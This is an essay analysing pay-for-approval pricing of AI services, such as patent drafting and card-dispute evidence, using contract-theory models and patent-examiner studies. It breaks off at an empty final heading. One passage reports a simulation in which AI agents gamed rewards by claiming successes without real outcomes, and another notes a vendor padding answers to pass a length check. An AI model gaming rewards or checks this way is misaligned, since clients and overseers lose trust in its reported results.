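# Paying AI Services for Passing a Human Evaluator: What the Contracts Reward

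## How pay-for-approval contracts work and where AI is sold this way

Under a pay-for-approval contract, the buyer owes all or part of the seller's fee only if a third party, such as a patent examiner, exam marker, bank or regulator, approves the work. Lawyers and consultants have long worked on such terms, and a handful of firms now sell AI-produced work on them too. It is unclear whether these contracts reward good work or just work that gets approved, since the two can differ.

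For example, an inventor hires a company to draft a patent application with AI. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reads the application and allows or rejects its claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent's owner can stop others from doing. The inventor pays only if the examiner allows at least one claim.

A San Francisco startup, Fearn, came close to exactly this in the summer of 2026. In June Fearn sold only drafts, at a flat $2,000 each, and told inventors to take them to their own lawyers. Six weeks later, as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can't Sign It*, Fearn had set up its own patent firm, which files the application and argues it through examination for a staged series of fees. If the examiner allows no claims, Fearn refunds the cost of the non-provisional filing. (A non-provisional is the full application that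 an examiner reads. A provisional only secures an early date.)

A refund on refusal is nearly the same as a fee on approval. The main difference is that the company holds the client's money until the patent is decided. Fearn's *Pricing* page for November 2026 puts the US filing at month 12 and the responses to the examiner at year three or later, so the client in effect lends a young company the fee for a couple of years, at the risk that it fails before it can repay. The refund also covers only part of the bill. The November prices are $12,000 for a US non-provisional application, including government fees, and $2,500 for each response to the examiner. If the summer's refund term applies at those prices, an inventor who is refused after two responses gets $12,000 back and loses $5,000.

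### The parties, the money and the information

The inventor is the client, who buys the work and needs the approval. Fearn is the vendor, which supplies the work and earns the fee. The examiner is the evaluator, who approves or rejects the application. The public isn't party to the contract. It includes competitors who have to design around the patent and investors who take a granted patent as a sign that somebody checked. Fearn tells startups that investors and acquirers value issued patents over pending ones.

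The client pays the vendor and gets the money back if the application fails. The evaluator receives none of the payment that depends on the outcome. The inventor sends notes to the vendor, who submits an application to the examiner. The examiner sends any objections back to the vendor, who can amend the application and try again. The University of Iowa Research Foundation, in *Additional details regarding patent prosecution*, warns its inventors that almost all applications are initially rejected. The attorney responds, with or without changing the application, and the examiner then issues either a notice of allowance or a final rejection, which still may not end the matter.

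Applicants have no general duty to tell the Office that they used AI, so, as Steptoe points out, the examiner may be unable to tell from the file where a particular version of the invention came from. The software could have made up a version that no inventor ever conceived. As a safeguard, the person who presents a paper to the Office must sign it, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry. Under the USPTO's guidance, simply trusting an AI tool doesn't count as a reasonable inquiry. Steptoe searched the Office's public register under the name of Fearn's patent firm and found one practitioner.

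The client also can't tell whether the patent is worth having. According to the USC Stevens Center's *AI in Patents* (2026), a patent's value comes from how its drafters position it against earlier inventions, competitors and future licensing deals, not from how well it reads. Licensing also depends heavily on test data showing that the technology works and outperforms what already exists. None of this affects the refund, so the vendor keeps the fee even if the examiner allows only a single narrow claim.

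*Quality* is what the work is worth to the client or the public, whether or not anyone approves it. *Persuasion* is anything that raises the chance of approval without raising quality. It includes honest tactics, such as laying out a weak application the way a particular examiner likes. The scope for persuasion depends a good deal on the *false approval rate*, the share of bad work that the evaluator approves. If that rate were zero, a vendor could not earn an approval fee from bad work.

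A *contingency fee*, or success fee, is owed only on success, often as a share of the sum won. People who represent applicants for US disability benefits receive 25 percent of the benefits that build up while the client waits for a decision, up to a cap. *Attorneys Secure Disability Benefits Faster*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a study of initial decisions made between 2010 and 2014, in which attorneys raised the share of applicants who won at the first stage from a third to more than half. Persuasion could explain the increase, but the researchers interpreted it as attorneys securing earlier awards for people who would otherwise have won only on appeal. Both the representatives and the evaluators in this market are human, so the study applies to AI vendors only by analogy, but it shows that a jump in approvals under a success fee isn't proof that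 anything has gone wrong.

### Who decides that the fee is due

Most AI pricing does not depend on anyone approving the output. A client who pays per token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes) pays for use, whatever the model produces. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook*, an investor's guide from February 2026, sorts AI prices by whether the client pays for consumption, completed tasks or successful outcomes.

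The outcome category needs splitting again by who judges the outcome. A company buying software that has to pass the company's own tests can run those tests and refuse to pay if the software fails. The client has reason to be sceptical because its own money is at stake. Under a pay-for-approval contract, the client has much less reason to be sceptical, because client and vendor both want approval. That leaves only the evaluator to question the work, and the evaluator isn't a party to the contract and usually has many other files to review.

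### How AI is priced in late 2026

Outcome pricing in the broad sense is spreading. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could choose to pay only when OpenAI's system completes a task, such as handling a customer support interaction. A month earlier, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate IT teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*).

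Anthropic has a stake in the same shift through Ode, a $1.5 billion firm that installs AI in other companies. Anthropic launched Ode in July with the investment firm Blackstone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). By November Ode was pressing clients to pay for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. But under 10 percent of its clients pay performance bonuses and most pay a fixed fee, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents, so the figure deserves some caution. One fixed-fee project, priced at a few million dollars, produced an agent that cut the time a software company needs to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer, a result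 the client can measure itself.

The best figure for how common outcome-based pricing is comes from the investment firm ICONIQ, which surveyed about 305 executives at software companies building AI products in the second quarter of 2026. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) found that 23 percent used outcome-based pricing, up from 18 percent six months before. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026) put subscriptions at 57 percent and pricing by consumption at 42 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the average company uses 1.7 pricing models. The 23 percent therefore includes any company that uses outcome-based pricing somewhere, and the share of revenue that depends on outcomes could be far smaller. In the second quarter of 2025 the figure was only 2 percent, according to SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*. The rise from 2 to 18 percent in about half a year is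 so steep that some of it may reflect a change in who answered or in what they took "outcome" to mean.

What they take it to mean is a real problem in customer service, where outcome pricing is easiest to observe. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* compares the terms of three large software vendors:

| Product | What the client pays for | Price | What settles the matter |
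| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zendesk AI agents | A problem solved with no human help | About $2, or $1.50 with committed volume | The user confirms, or goes quiet for up to 72 hours and Zendesk's AI check agrees |
| HubSpot Customer Agent | A conversation finished with no handoff to a person | $0.50 | No handoff, typically after a period of silence |
| HubSpot Prospecting Agent | A sales lead recommended for outreach | $1 | The agent's own judgment |
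| Salesforce Agentforce (one of three options) | A conversation of up to 24 hours, successful or not | $2 | Nothing to settle |

Under a 72-hour rule, the vendor may bill for a shopper who goes quiet, whether the shopper got an answer or gave up in disgust. The vendor's own software decides what to bill, so any problem with this rule isn't one of persuading an outside evaluator. The client can dispute the invoice or cancel.

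Vendors take on risk under such terms. Intercom, another customer service company, priced its Fin agent at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Fin's margins later recovered.

None of the customer service prices above depends on a third party's approval, and nothing in the reported terms suggests that OpenAI's or Ode's prices do. ICONIQ's headline figure doesn't separate contracts by who judges the outcome.

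### AI vendors paid on a third party's approval

A few AI services are sold this way. Most of the information about them comes from the vendors' own pages, which list terms and prices but include very little about how the approved work held up later.

The clearest example is in card payments. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card decides whether the merchant keeps the money. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, sells a product called Smart Disputes that uses AI to gather the merchant's evidence and submit it, automatically if the merchant does nothing. Stripe states on its *Smart Disputes* page that it can't guarantee a win because the bank makes the final decision, and it charges a fee for the product only if the merchant wins. Stripe is the vendor, the merchant is the client and the bank is the evaluator. If the bank mistakenly sides with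 the merchant, the cardholder bears the loss.

In *Analyzing the evidence that helps businesses win "product not received" disputes*, Strubel and Chandy, two members of the product's team, compared win rates across one million disputes over 16 weeks. For physical goods, the win rate was 27 percentage points higher in disputes with delivery confirmation than in those without it. A map of where the carrier scanned the package was associated with another 15 points, and a signature with two more. These are correlations, and merchants who can produce a delivery map are presumably also the ones who delivered the parcel. If so, the banks are mostly deciding these disputes correctly.

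Strubel and Chandy also found that, among sellers of digital goods, proof of a full refund made through Stripe was associated with a win rate 63 points higher, while proof of a refund by some other route, such as store credit, was associated with one only six points higher. Some of that gap may be fair, since store credit isn't as good as money back. But they suggest a different reason. Banks can act only on what they can verify, so a merchant with a good case can lose by having the wrong kind of proof.

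Stripe also tailors the content and structure of each evidence packet to the card network, region, individual bank and stated reason for the dispute. Tailoring a packet to a bank's habits is persuasion by the definition above, because it doesn't change whether the parcel arrived. It might, however, just put true facts where that bank's staff look for them. Strubel and Chandy don't give a figure for how many more disputes this wins.

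At least one patent service offers a refund similar to Fearn's. PatentYogi fully refunds its "guaranteed patent grant package" if the patent office refuses the application, according to its *Why we are the best* page. A licensed human practitioner assists the client and AI searches for earlier inventions, so the package is only partly a sale of AI work.

Flat fees are common among AI patent services, and several offers that sound like pay for approval are not. An AI patent tool listed on the product directory Peerlist advertises "outcome-driven pricing" but charges for each matter delivered, whether or not the patent is allowed. Rapacke Law Group's *The Best Artificial Intelligence Patent Search Tools* promises a refund if the firm's own AI-aided search finds that the invention isn't new, so the firm, rather than a patent examiner, decides whether a refund is due. Bold Patents, a conventional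 flat-fee firm, explicitly excludes examiners' rejections from its guarantee. In *The Bold Confidence Guarantees™*, its founder, Houvener, promises to fix the firm's own errors for free, but he says a rejection is a normal part of the process and doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

Cheaper drafting could lead more firms to offer refunds. Paximal, an AI drafting company, told a Stanford group that it does a 20-to-30-hour job in two or three hours of attorney time, according to Stanford Law School's *Paximal* page. If the company's estimate is even roughly right, a failed application costs the vendor much less than it used to, and the vendor can more easily afford to refund failures.

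AI vendors may well charge on approval for permits, insurance appeals and regulatory filings too, and contracts that tie payment for an AI tutor to pupils' exam results work similarly. Plinth, a British company, tried this for grant applications and stopped. It charged charities 2 percent of any grant they won with its AI writer and nothing if they lost (*How our "no win, no fee" grant writing service works*). Human grant writers mostly avoid such fees, which the field considers unethical and often prohibits (Lee 2024, *Grant Writing Fees*). In *An update on no-win, no-fee*, Plinth said it dropped them for lack of demand. Many charities had suggested the idea, but they didn't want it when Plinth offered it alongside other ways to pay, including a one-off fee.

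## When a success fee rewards quality and when it rewards persuasion

A vendor paid on approval can earn more by doing better work or by getting more of its bad work past the evaluator. Its choice depends on what each costs and how much each raises the chance of approval.

### A model of the vendor's choice

Suppose every piece of work is either good or bad, and let *p* be the probability that it is good. The evaluator approves good work at rate *g* and bad work at rate *b*, the false approval rate. The chance of approval, *A*, is then

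*A* = *pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The first term is good work that gets approved and the second is bad work that gets approved.

If the vendor improves its work, some pieces that would have been bad become good, and their chance of approval rises from *b* to *g*. So *A* rises by (*g* − *b*) times the increase in *p*. The difference *g* − *b* measures how well the evaluator tells good work from bad. If the evaluator approved both at the same rate, the fee would give the vendor no reason to improve its work.

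If the vendor instead finds a way to get bad work approved more often, *A* rises by 1 − *p* times the increase in *b*, because the trick only helps with the share of the work that is bad. (A vendor can also raise *g*, for instance by arranging genuine evidence the way a bank likes it. That kind of persuasion just saves good work from a wrongful rejection, and the example below is about raising *b*.)

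The vendor's extra income is the rise in *A* times the fee. Doubling the fee doubles the returns to both quality and persuasion, so their ratio stays the same.

In a hypothetical example, half of a vendor's work is good, the evaluator approves 90 percent of good work and 30 percent of bad work, and the success fee is $2,000. For $100 per piece, the vendor can raise the share of good work to 60 percent, say by searching more thoroughly for earlier inventions. For another $100 per piece, it can raise the approval rate for bad work to 50 percent.

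| What the vendor buys | Chance of approval | Gain after costs | Good share of approved work | Bad pieces approved per 100 submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 60% | $0 | 75% | 15 |
| Quality | 66% | $20 | 82% | 12 |
| Persuasion | 70% | $100 | 64% | 25 |
| Both | 74% | $80 | 73% | 20 |

The vendor spends only on persuasion. Without that option, improving the work would have been profitable, but persuasion raises the false approval rate to 50 percent, which reduces *g* − *b* from 0.6 to 0.4. The same improvement now adds only $80 in expected fees and costs $100. Persuasion therefore lets more bad work through and makes good work less profitable.

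Changing the fee doesn't fix this. Below $1,000, the vendor spends on neither quality nor persuasion. Between $1,000 and $2,500 it spends only on persuasion, and above $2,500 it spends on both. More good work gets approved at the high fee (54 pieces in 100, against 45), which may be all the client cares about. But a larger share of the approved work is bad than when the vendor spends on neither.

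### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied a similar problem since at least the 1980s. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their attention between tasks their employer can measure and tasks it can't. Their running example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Unlike the neglect that critics feared, this is persuasion in the sense used here, because the scores went up without the pupils learning anything.

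In their model, the best rate of pay for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The *C* terms describe how effort burdens the worker, and *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the tasks compete for attention, the second term is a deduction, and it can be large enough to make any bonus a mistake. If doing one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the second term becomes an addition. A lab test for a patent might work this way, because the data could help convince the examiner and would also make the patent easier to license.

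Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home remodelling contractor whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. A job done without any such care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus only on punctuality, so the client does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The case for flat fees may not extend to AI vendors. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of careful work without extra pay, because people enjoy working up to a point. I doubt that anything similar holds for a company that pays for every token its model produces. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that a subscription gives an AI provider a reason to lower quality to save money, and that charging per token gives it a reason to be wordy. They favour paying for performance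 but warn that evaluating AI output is noisy and costly.

The vendor in the example above also differs from the teacher because it can pay for both quality and persuasion. It doesn't invest in quality because persuasion has made the evaluator worse at recognising it. If the same staff hours could go to either, competition for those hours would be another reason to neglect quality.

### How much approval reveals

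Whether approval deserves any weight in the fee depends on how much it reveals about the vendor's work. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply a standard result called the informativeness principle, which is that pay should depend on each signal in proportion to how much it reveals about the agent's effort. Their model has a signal about outcomes and a signal about inputs, such as hours worked, and the best contract satisfies

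weight on outcomes / weight on inputs = noise in the input signal / noise in the outcome signal

with noise measured as variance. If outcomes are four times as noisy as inputs, they should get a quarter of the weight. A second result is that when either signal gets noisier, less of the pay should vary at all, since the consultant takes on risk and the client learns little in exchange. (The article is theory, checked informally against published pricing. The authors disclose informal talks with three Accenture executives and a general gift from Accenture to the Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson works.)

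A contract that pays only on approval makes the whole fee depend on one outcome. AI makes this more reasonable, because hours are no longer a good measure of what a consultant put in. But Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos divide the noise in outcomes into measurement error and attribution, and better instruments can reduce only the first. A patent examiner's decision is recorded perfectly, but it depends on the invention as well as the drafting, so a careless draft of a brilliant invention may still be approved.

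Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos list third-party verification among the ways to reduce measurement error. That works if the third party is hard to persuade. In the example, approval multiplies the odds that a piece is good by *g*/*b*, which falls from 3 to 1.8 after the vendor buys persuasion. Approval from the same evaluator, reading the same kind of file, is then weaker evidence of quality. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos similarly caution that a party may try to influence a measure once it knows that the measure sets its pay.

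*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) simulates AI agents under different reward schemes. With no reward scheme, agents reached a verified success on 54.4 percent of tasks and gamed 33 percent. Adding a simple reward left both figures almost unchanged, but the client's net value fell from 5,269 to −3,166 because it was now paying for successes that agents could claim without changing the true outcome. A contract with better incentives cut gaming to 15 percent, but the client's net value was still −766. Only a scheme that combined the contract with verification and a lasting record did better than no reward scheme, with 81 percent verified success and a net value of 6,986. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they show how such a failure could happen, not how often it does.

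### Evaluators who expect to be gamed

A sensible evaluator would expect some gaming and adjust for it, unlike the passive evaluator assumed so far. There is a body of theory on how to adjust.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a decision-maker who sees a number, such as a credit score or a website's features, and makes a decision that rises with it. The number a person produces is

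*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *η* is what the person would have produced naturally, *γ* is their skill at gaming, *m* is how easy the number is to manipulate, and *β* is how strongly the decision responds to the number. The decision-maker wants to know *η*. A stronger response makes people game more, which makes *x* a worse guide to *η*.

In their illustration, a naive decision-maker starts at *β* = 1. People react, the decision-maker re-estimates, and this repeats until *β* settles at 0.7, which is exactly the response the data justify. But the decision-maker would do better to commit to something like 0.6, even though the data produced under that rule would justify 0.75. Deliberately ignoring some of the evidence helps because it makes the evidence more reliable. A lender with many competitors can't easily do this, since a bank that underuses credit scores loses business to one that doesn't.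 A patent office has no competitors for the patents it grants, so it at least has the option.

A smaller success fee can also limit the harm from persuasion. Suppose the client in the example pays $660 up front and $900 on approval, which averages $1,200, the same as paying $2,000 only on approval. Persuasion would now bring in $90 and cost $100, so the vendor doesn't spend money on it, and the good share of approved work stays at 75 percent instead of falling to 64 percent. The vendor still has no incentive to spend money on quality, so the smaller fee prevents the decline without improving the work.

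A companion paper, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), shows that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, people's actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural qualities. This matters to a client who chooses between vendors by their record. In the example, a vendor that invested only in quality wins approval 66 percent of the time and one that invested only in persuasion wins it 70 percent of the time, so a client who picks the vendor with the higher approval rate gets the worse work.

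A larger fee leaves the ratio of returns unchanged only if *p*, *g* and *b* stay the same, but the fee affects how hard vendors try to change them.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) deals directly with yes-or-no approval. Its example is carmakers that used software to lower their cars' emissions during tests. In the model, the test-taker can secretly fake its result, at a cost that grows with the gap between the fake result and the true one. The evaluator chooses the test knowing this.

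Some made-up figures show how Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution works. Products have a true score between −30 and 30, and those scoring 0 or more deserve approval. Faking costs $100 per point and approval is worth $2,000, so no seller will fake more than 20 points. If the pass mark is 0, sellers will fake a pass for products with true scores as low as −20. If the pass mark is 20, faking a pass for an undeserving product would cost more than approval is worth. Sellers will still fake a pass for products that score between 0 and 20, but those products deserve approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test depends on it.

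If approval is worth $4,000 instead, the pass mark would have to be 40, which is off the scale. Even at the highest possible pass mark, 30, any product with a true score above −10 gains by faking. The evaluator can stop this only by approving some undeserving products at their true scores, just often enough that faking isn't worth the money. A product just below 0 would have to pass a quarter of the time. If faking gets much cheaper, the best test also rejects some good products. If faking costs nothing, the test is useless unless the evaluator can detect it, which is why Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking is cheap.

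Doubling the value of approval has the same effect in this model as halving the cost of faking. That is a reason to worry about success fees in particular. To set the mark, the evaluator has to know roughly what approval is worth to the other side, and an examiner ordinarily has no reason to know how the drafter is paid. AI could also lower the cost of some kinds of faking, but how much would have to be measured for each kind of evaluator.

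The shape of the fee also affects how much persuasion earns. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) derives contracts for sharing a risky income that one party can misreport at a cost. The best contract that prevents all misreporting is flat over low outcomes and then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar reported, so exaggerating a bit never earns much. A fee due on approval instead stays at zero until the work reaches the approval threshold, then jumps to the full amount, so a little persuasion earns the most when the work falls just short. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract sometimes tolerates some falsification, because preventing all of it costs too much.

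### The case for success fees

A flat fee isn't better by default, because the vendor in the example would gain nothing from quality and would save money by letting it decline. If the vendor couldn't use persuasion, a $2,000 success fee would lead it to improve its work, and 82 percent of approved work would be good.

Success fees also put the risk on the party that can bear it more easily. An inventor with one application who pays a flat $1,200 has a 40 percent chance of getting nothing for it. A vendor that files 1,000 applications at $2,000 on approval expects to collect $1.2 million, and if the outcomes are independent it will rarely miss that by more than about 5 percent. (They may not be independent. A change in the patent office's policy on AI drafting would hit them all at once.)

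The vendor also usually knows more than the client about its own work and the odds of success. Danzon's *Contingent fees for personal injury litigation* compared lawyers paid a share of the winnings with lawyers paid by the hour. If neither side minds risk, the contingency fee leads the lawyer to put in as much effort as a fully informed client would have paid for by the hour, for the same expected fee. A client who dislikes risk is strictly better off with the contingency fee.

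Danzon's result strongly supports success fees, but only as a way to get effort that serves the client. A fully informed merchant who wants to win a card dispute might well pay for persuasion. The result is about plaintiffs and human lawyers. If it carries over to AI vendors, the fee makes the vendor act as the client would wish, and the cardholder on the other side has to rely on the bank.

A client can also learn something from a vendor's willingness to work for a success fee. Rubinfeld and Scotchmer (1993), in *Contingent Fees for Attorneys*, show that when each side knows things the other doesn't, the choice of fee can signal the quality of a lawyer's advice or of a client's case. Suppose a client offers a choice of $1,400 flat or $2,000 on approval. A vendor whose work is good 80 percent of the time expects $1,560 from the success fee and takes it. A vendor whose work is good half the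 time expects $1,200 and takes the flat fee. But a vendor with the same mediocre work and a false approval rate of 70 percent would expect $1,600 and also take the success fee, so the choice signals how likely the vendor is to win approval, whether or not its work is good.

Perhaps the best argument for these contracts is that the evaluator may be a much better judge than the client. Even a mediocre evaluator can judge better than a client who is guessing. Suppose the client decided for itself whether the fee was due, and approved 90 percent of good drafts and 70 percent of bad ones because it can't read patent claims well. The $100 improvement in quality would then raise the vendor's expected fee by only $40, compared with $120 when the examiner decides.

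A success fee pays a vendor nothing for finding that an invention is hopeless, even though that finding is useful to the client. *Brave New Data* (2026) suggests that this one-sidedness isn't necessarily a flaw. In its model, a client pays someone to look for evidence about which of two situations holds. When evidence is cheap to gather, the client should reward findings for either situation equally. When it is expensive, the best contract rewards findings for only one, even if the two situations are otherwise symmetrical.

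A stronger objection is that a fixed success fee is the same for a valuable patent and a worthless one. *Conditional Fees and Litigation*, an undated workshop paper, describes earlier findings that lawyers paid a share of the award adjust their effort to what is at stake, while lawyers paid a fixed premium for winning don't. A patent produces no award when it is approved, so vendors can't easily charge a share instead.

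Clients may also overpay. Engstrom and Holland Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, argue that the American market for personal injury lawyers doesn't behave like a competitive one, because clients pay little attention to fees and have trouble comparing lawyers. They oppose capping fees, which they expect would restrict access to lawyers and distort lawyers' incentives, and prefer giving clients better information. AI vendors' fees might be easier to compare because several vendors publish them, but clients can't learn much from a fee unless the vendor also publishes its approval rate.

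Success pay doesn't guarantee that an AI vendor will use its better model, either. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client who pays per success and stops after the first one. The vendor gets the same single payment whichever model it runs, so it prefers the one with the lower expected cost per success. The paper uses benchmark results for two of Anthropic's older models. The stronger has a 61 percent pass rate and costs 27.03 per attempt, while the weaker has a 50 percent pass rate and costs 8.05. That works out to about 44 per success for the stronger model and 16 for the weaker, so the vendor runs the weaker one. The client then needs two attempts on average instead of 1.6, which may matter little if the check is reliable. If the check makes mistakes, each extra attempt is another chance for bad work to pass, as a later section explains.

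### When approval is a good basis for pay

A success fee buys quality without persuasion only if it is high enough to make quality profitable but too low to make persuasion profitable. No such fee exists in the base example, because quality alone needs a fee of at least $1,667 to cover its cost, and persuasion becomes profitable at a lower fee.

Two changes create a range of fees that work. One is a better vendor. If 80 percent of the work is good initially and nothing else changes, the vendor spends only on quality at any fee between $1,667 and $5,000, because there is little bad work for persuasion to get past the evaluator. The same contract with the same evaluator can therefore reward quality in a good vendor and persuasion in a mediocre one. This is a problem for clients, who may choose success fees because they don't know which kind of vendor they have.

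The other change is to make persuasion more expensive. If raising the false approval rate costs $300 instead of $100, even the mediocre vendor spends money only on quality when the fee is between $1,667 and $3,750. Persuasion is more expensive when the evaluator relies on records that the vendor can't easily produce, such as a carrier's scan of a parcel, but probably not when the evaluator relies on how convincing a document sounds. A clawback, which a later section applies to this example, also weakens the incentive to pay for persuasion, because it makes bad work less profitable after it has been approved.

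Measures that look objective can fail this test. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment from *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026). A client wants a vendor to use GPT-4o rather than one of two cheaper models. The client sees the length of each answer for free and can pay another model to check it properly. Under the best contract for data from a public benchmark, the client pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, but checks every short answer and pays $0.47 if it's good. This left the client 14 percent better off than the best simpler contract. But the vendor in the experiment chooses only which model to run. A real vendor could run the cheapest model and tell it to write at least 250 tokens.

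The evaluator also has to judge what the client or the public cares about. An examiner might be excellent at telling new inventions from old ones but approve commercially worthless claims about as often as valuable ones. If "good" means commercially valuable, *g* and *b* are then nearly equal.

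## How far a skilled agent can sway a patent examiner

The number of hours an examiner has and the applicant's representative both affect whether the examiner finds that an invention meets the legal tests. The best evidence covers human attorneys and examiners between 2000 and 2012, so it applies to AI vendors only by analogy.

### From filing to allowance

An application contains the claims and a specification, which describes the invention and how to make it. Contractors sort new applications by technology. A supervisor then assigns each one, usually at random, to an examiner in an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same field.

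The examiner applies four legal tests. The invention must be useful and of a kind that patents can cover, the application must describe it clearly, the invention must be new, and it must not be obvious. For the last two tests, the examiner searches earlier patents and scientific literature, known as prior art. To reject a claim as not new, the examiner needs a single earlier document that covers all of it. Rejecting a claim as obvious takes longer and gives the applicant's attorney more to dispute, because the examiner usually has to draw on several documents and explain why someone skilled in the field would have combined them.

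The law puts the burden of proof on the examiner. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) explain in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejection has to grant the patent. A weak application can therefore succeed just because the examiner ran out of time to find the document that would have justified rejecting it.

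The examiner reports the result, usually a rejection, in a first office action. If the attorney's response leads to a "final" rejection, the applicant can still appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, file a follow-on application, or request continued examination. These requests have risen sharply, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*, partly because the Office has cut its backlog of new applications.

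### What an examiner can check in 20 hours

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, held focus groups with nearly 50 patent examiners. According to GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination* (2025), examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and the search for prior art can take half of that. The time allowed depends on the technology and the examiner's seniority. The same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications. A junior examiner might get 30.2 hours for the lure, more than double what the most senior examiners get.

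The Office measures examiners' output in "counts". An examiner earns 1.25 counts for a first office action and at most 0.5 for each later step, however much new material the applicant has sent in. Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality.

Examiners say some applicants take advantage of this. They file very broad claims, wait for the first rejection, and then rewrite the claims so heavily that the application is essentially new. One examiner had four hours for a final rejection, too little to re-examine a whole claim set. Others described applicants who list so many earlier patents in their disclosures that nobody could read them all. Officials at the Office gave a more innocent explanation for the rewriting. They said applicants often don't know at filing whether an invention will sell, so they put off the expense of careful claims. But if an application succeeds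 because the examiner had no time to search again, the rewriting was persuasion in the sense used here. Inexpensive software that drafts long amendments would make the tactic more affordable.

The Office checks examiners' work through supervisors, who review about 6 percent of office actions and don't have to pick them at random, and through a separate quality team, which reviews a random selection. In fiscal year 2023, 84 percent of patents met all four legal requirements. That figure is comparable to the good share of approved work in the earlier example, if "good" means legally valid. It doesn't give the false approval rate, which also depends on how many invalid applications came in, and nobody knows that number. Courts have found about 40 percent of litigated patents invalid, but this probably exaggerates the problem, because firms accused of infringement often license strong patents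 and contest weak ones in court.

### Less time, more grants

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether examiners approve more applications when they have less time. They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, to the pay grades of about 9,000 examiners. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents had 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14.

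Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners from grade to grade. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, since those who stay and win promotion may have been more lenient from the start. As examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14, their grant rate went up by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after a further adjustment for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68 percent.

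The rate jumped at each promotion and then tended to drift down until the next one. If examiners simply became more lenient with age, it would have kept rising between promotions.

Another possible explanation is weaker supervision, because the top promotions let examiners sign off on their own work. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which didn't let them do this. They also found that obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fell the most. This isn't conclusive, since an examiner who was slacking off might also drop the most laborious work. The downward drift is harder to explain by weaker supervision, because supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then gradually become stricter again.

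To test the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44 percent of the patents had succeeded at both foreign offices, but those that examiners granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have done so than those granted at grade 7. The extra patents were only part of the pool, so they must have been considerably weaker than the rest to lower its success rate that much. In terms of the earlier model, *g*/*b* fell, so an approval from a hurried examiner was weaker evidence of a good invention.

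Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner the time allotted to grade 7 examiners would cut the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. They later told congressional staff that doubling examination time would cut it by 19 points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). These estimates may be too high for today's examiners, since the USPTO told senators that in October 2019 it began giving more time to the examiners who had the least.

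### Separating the attorney from the invention

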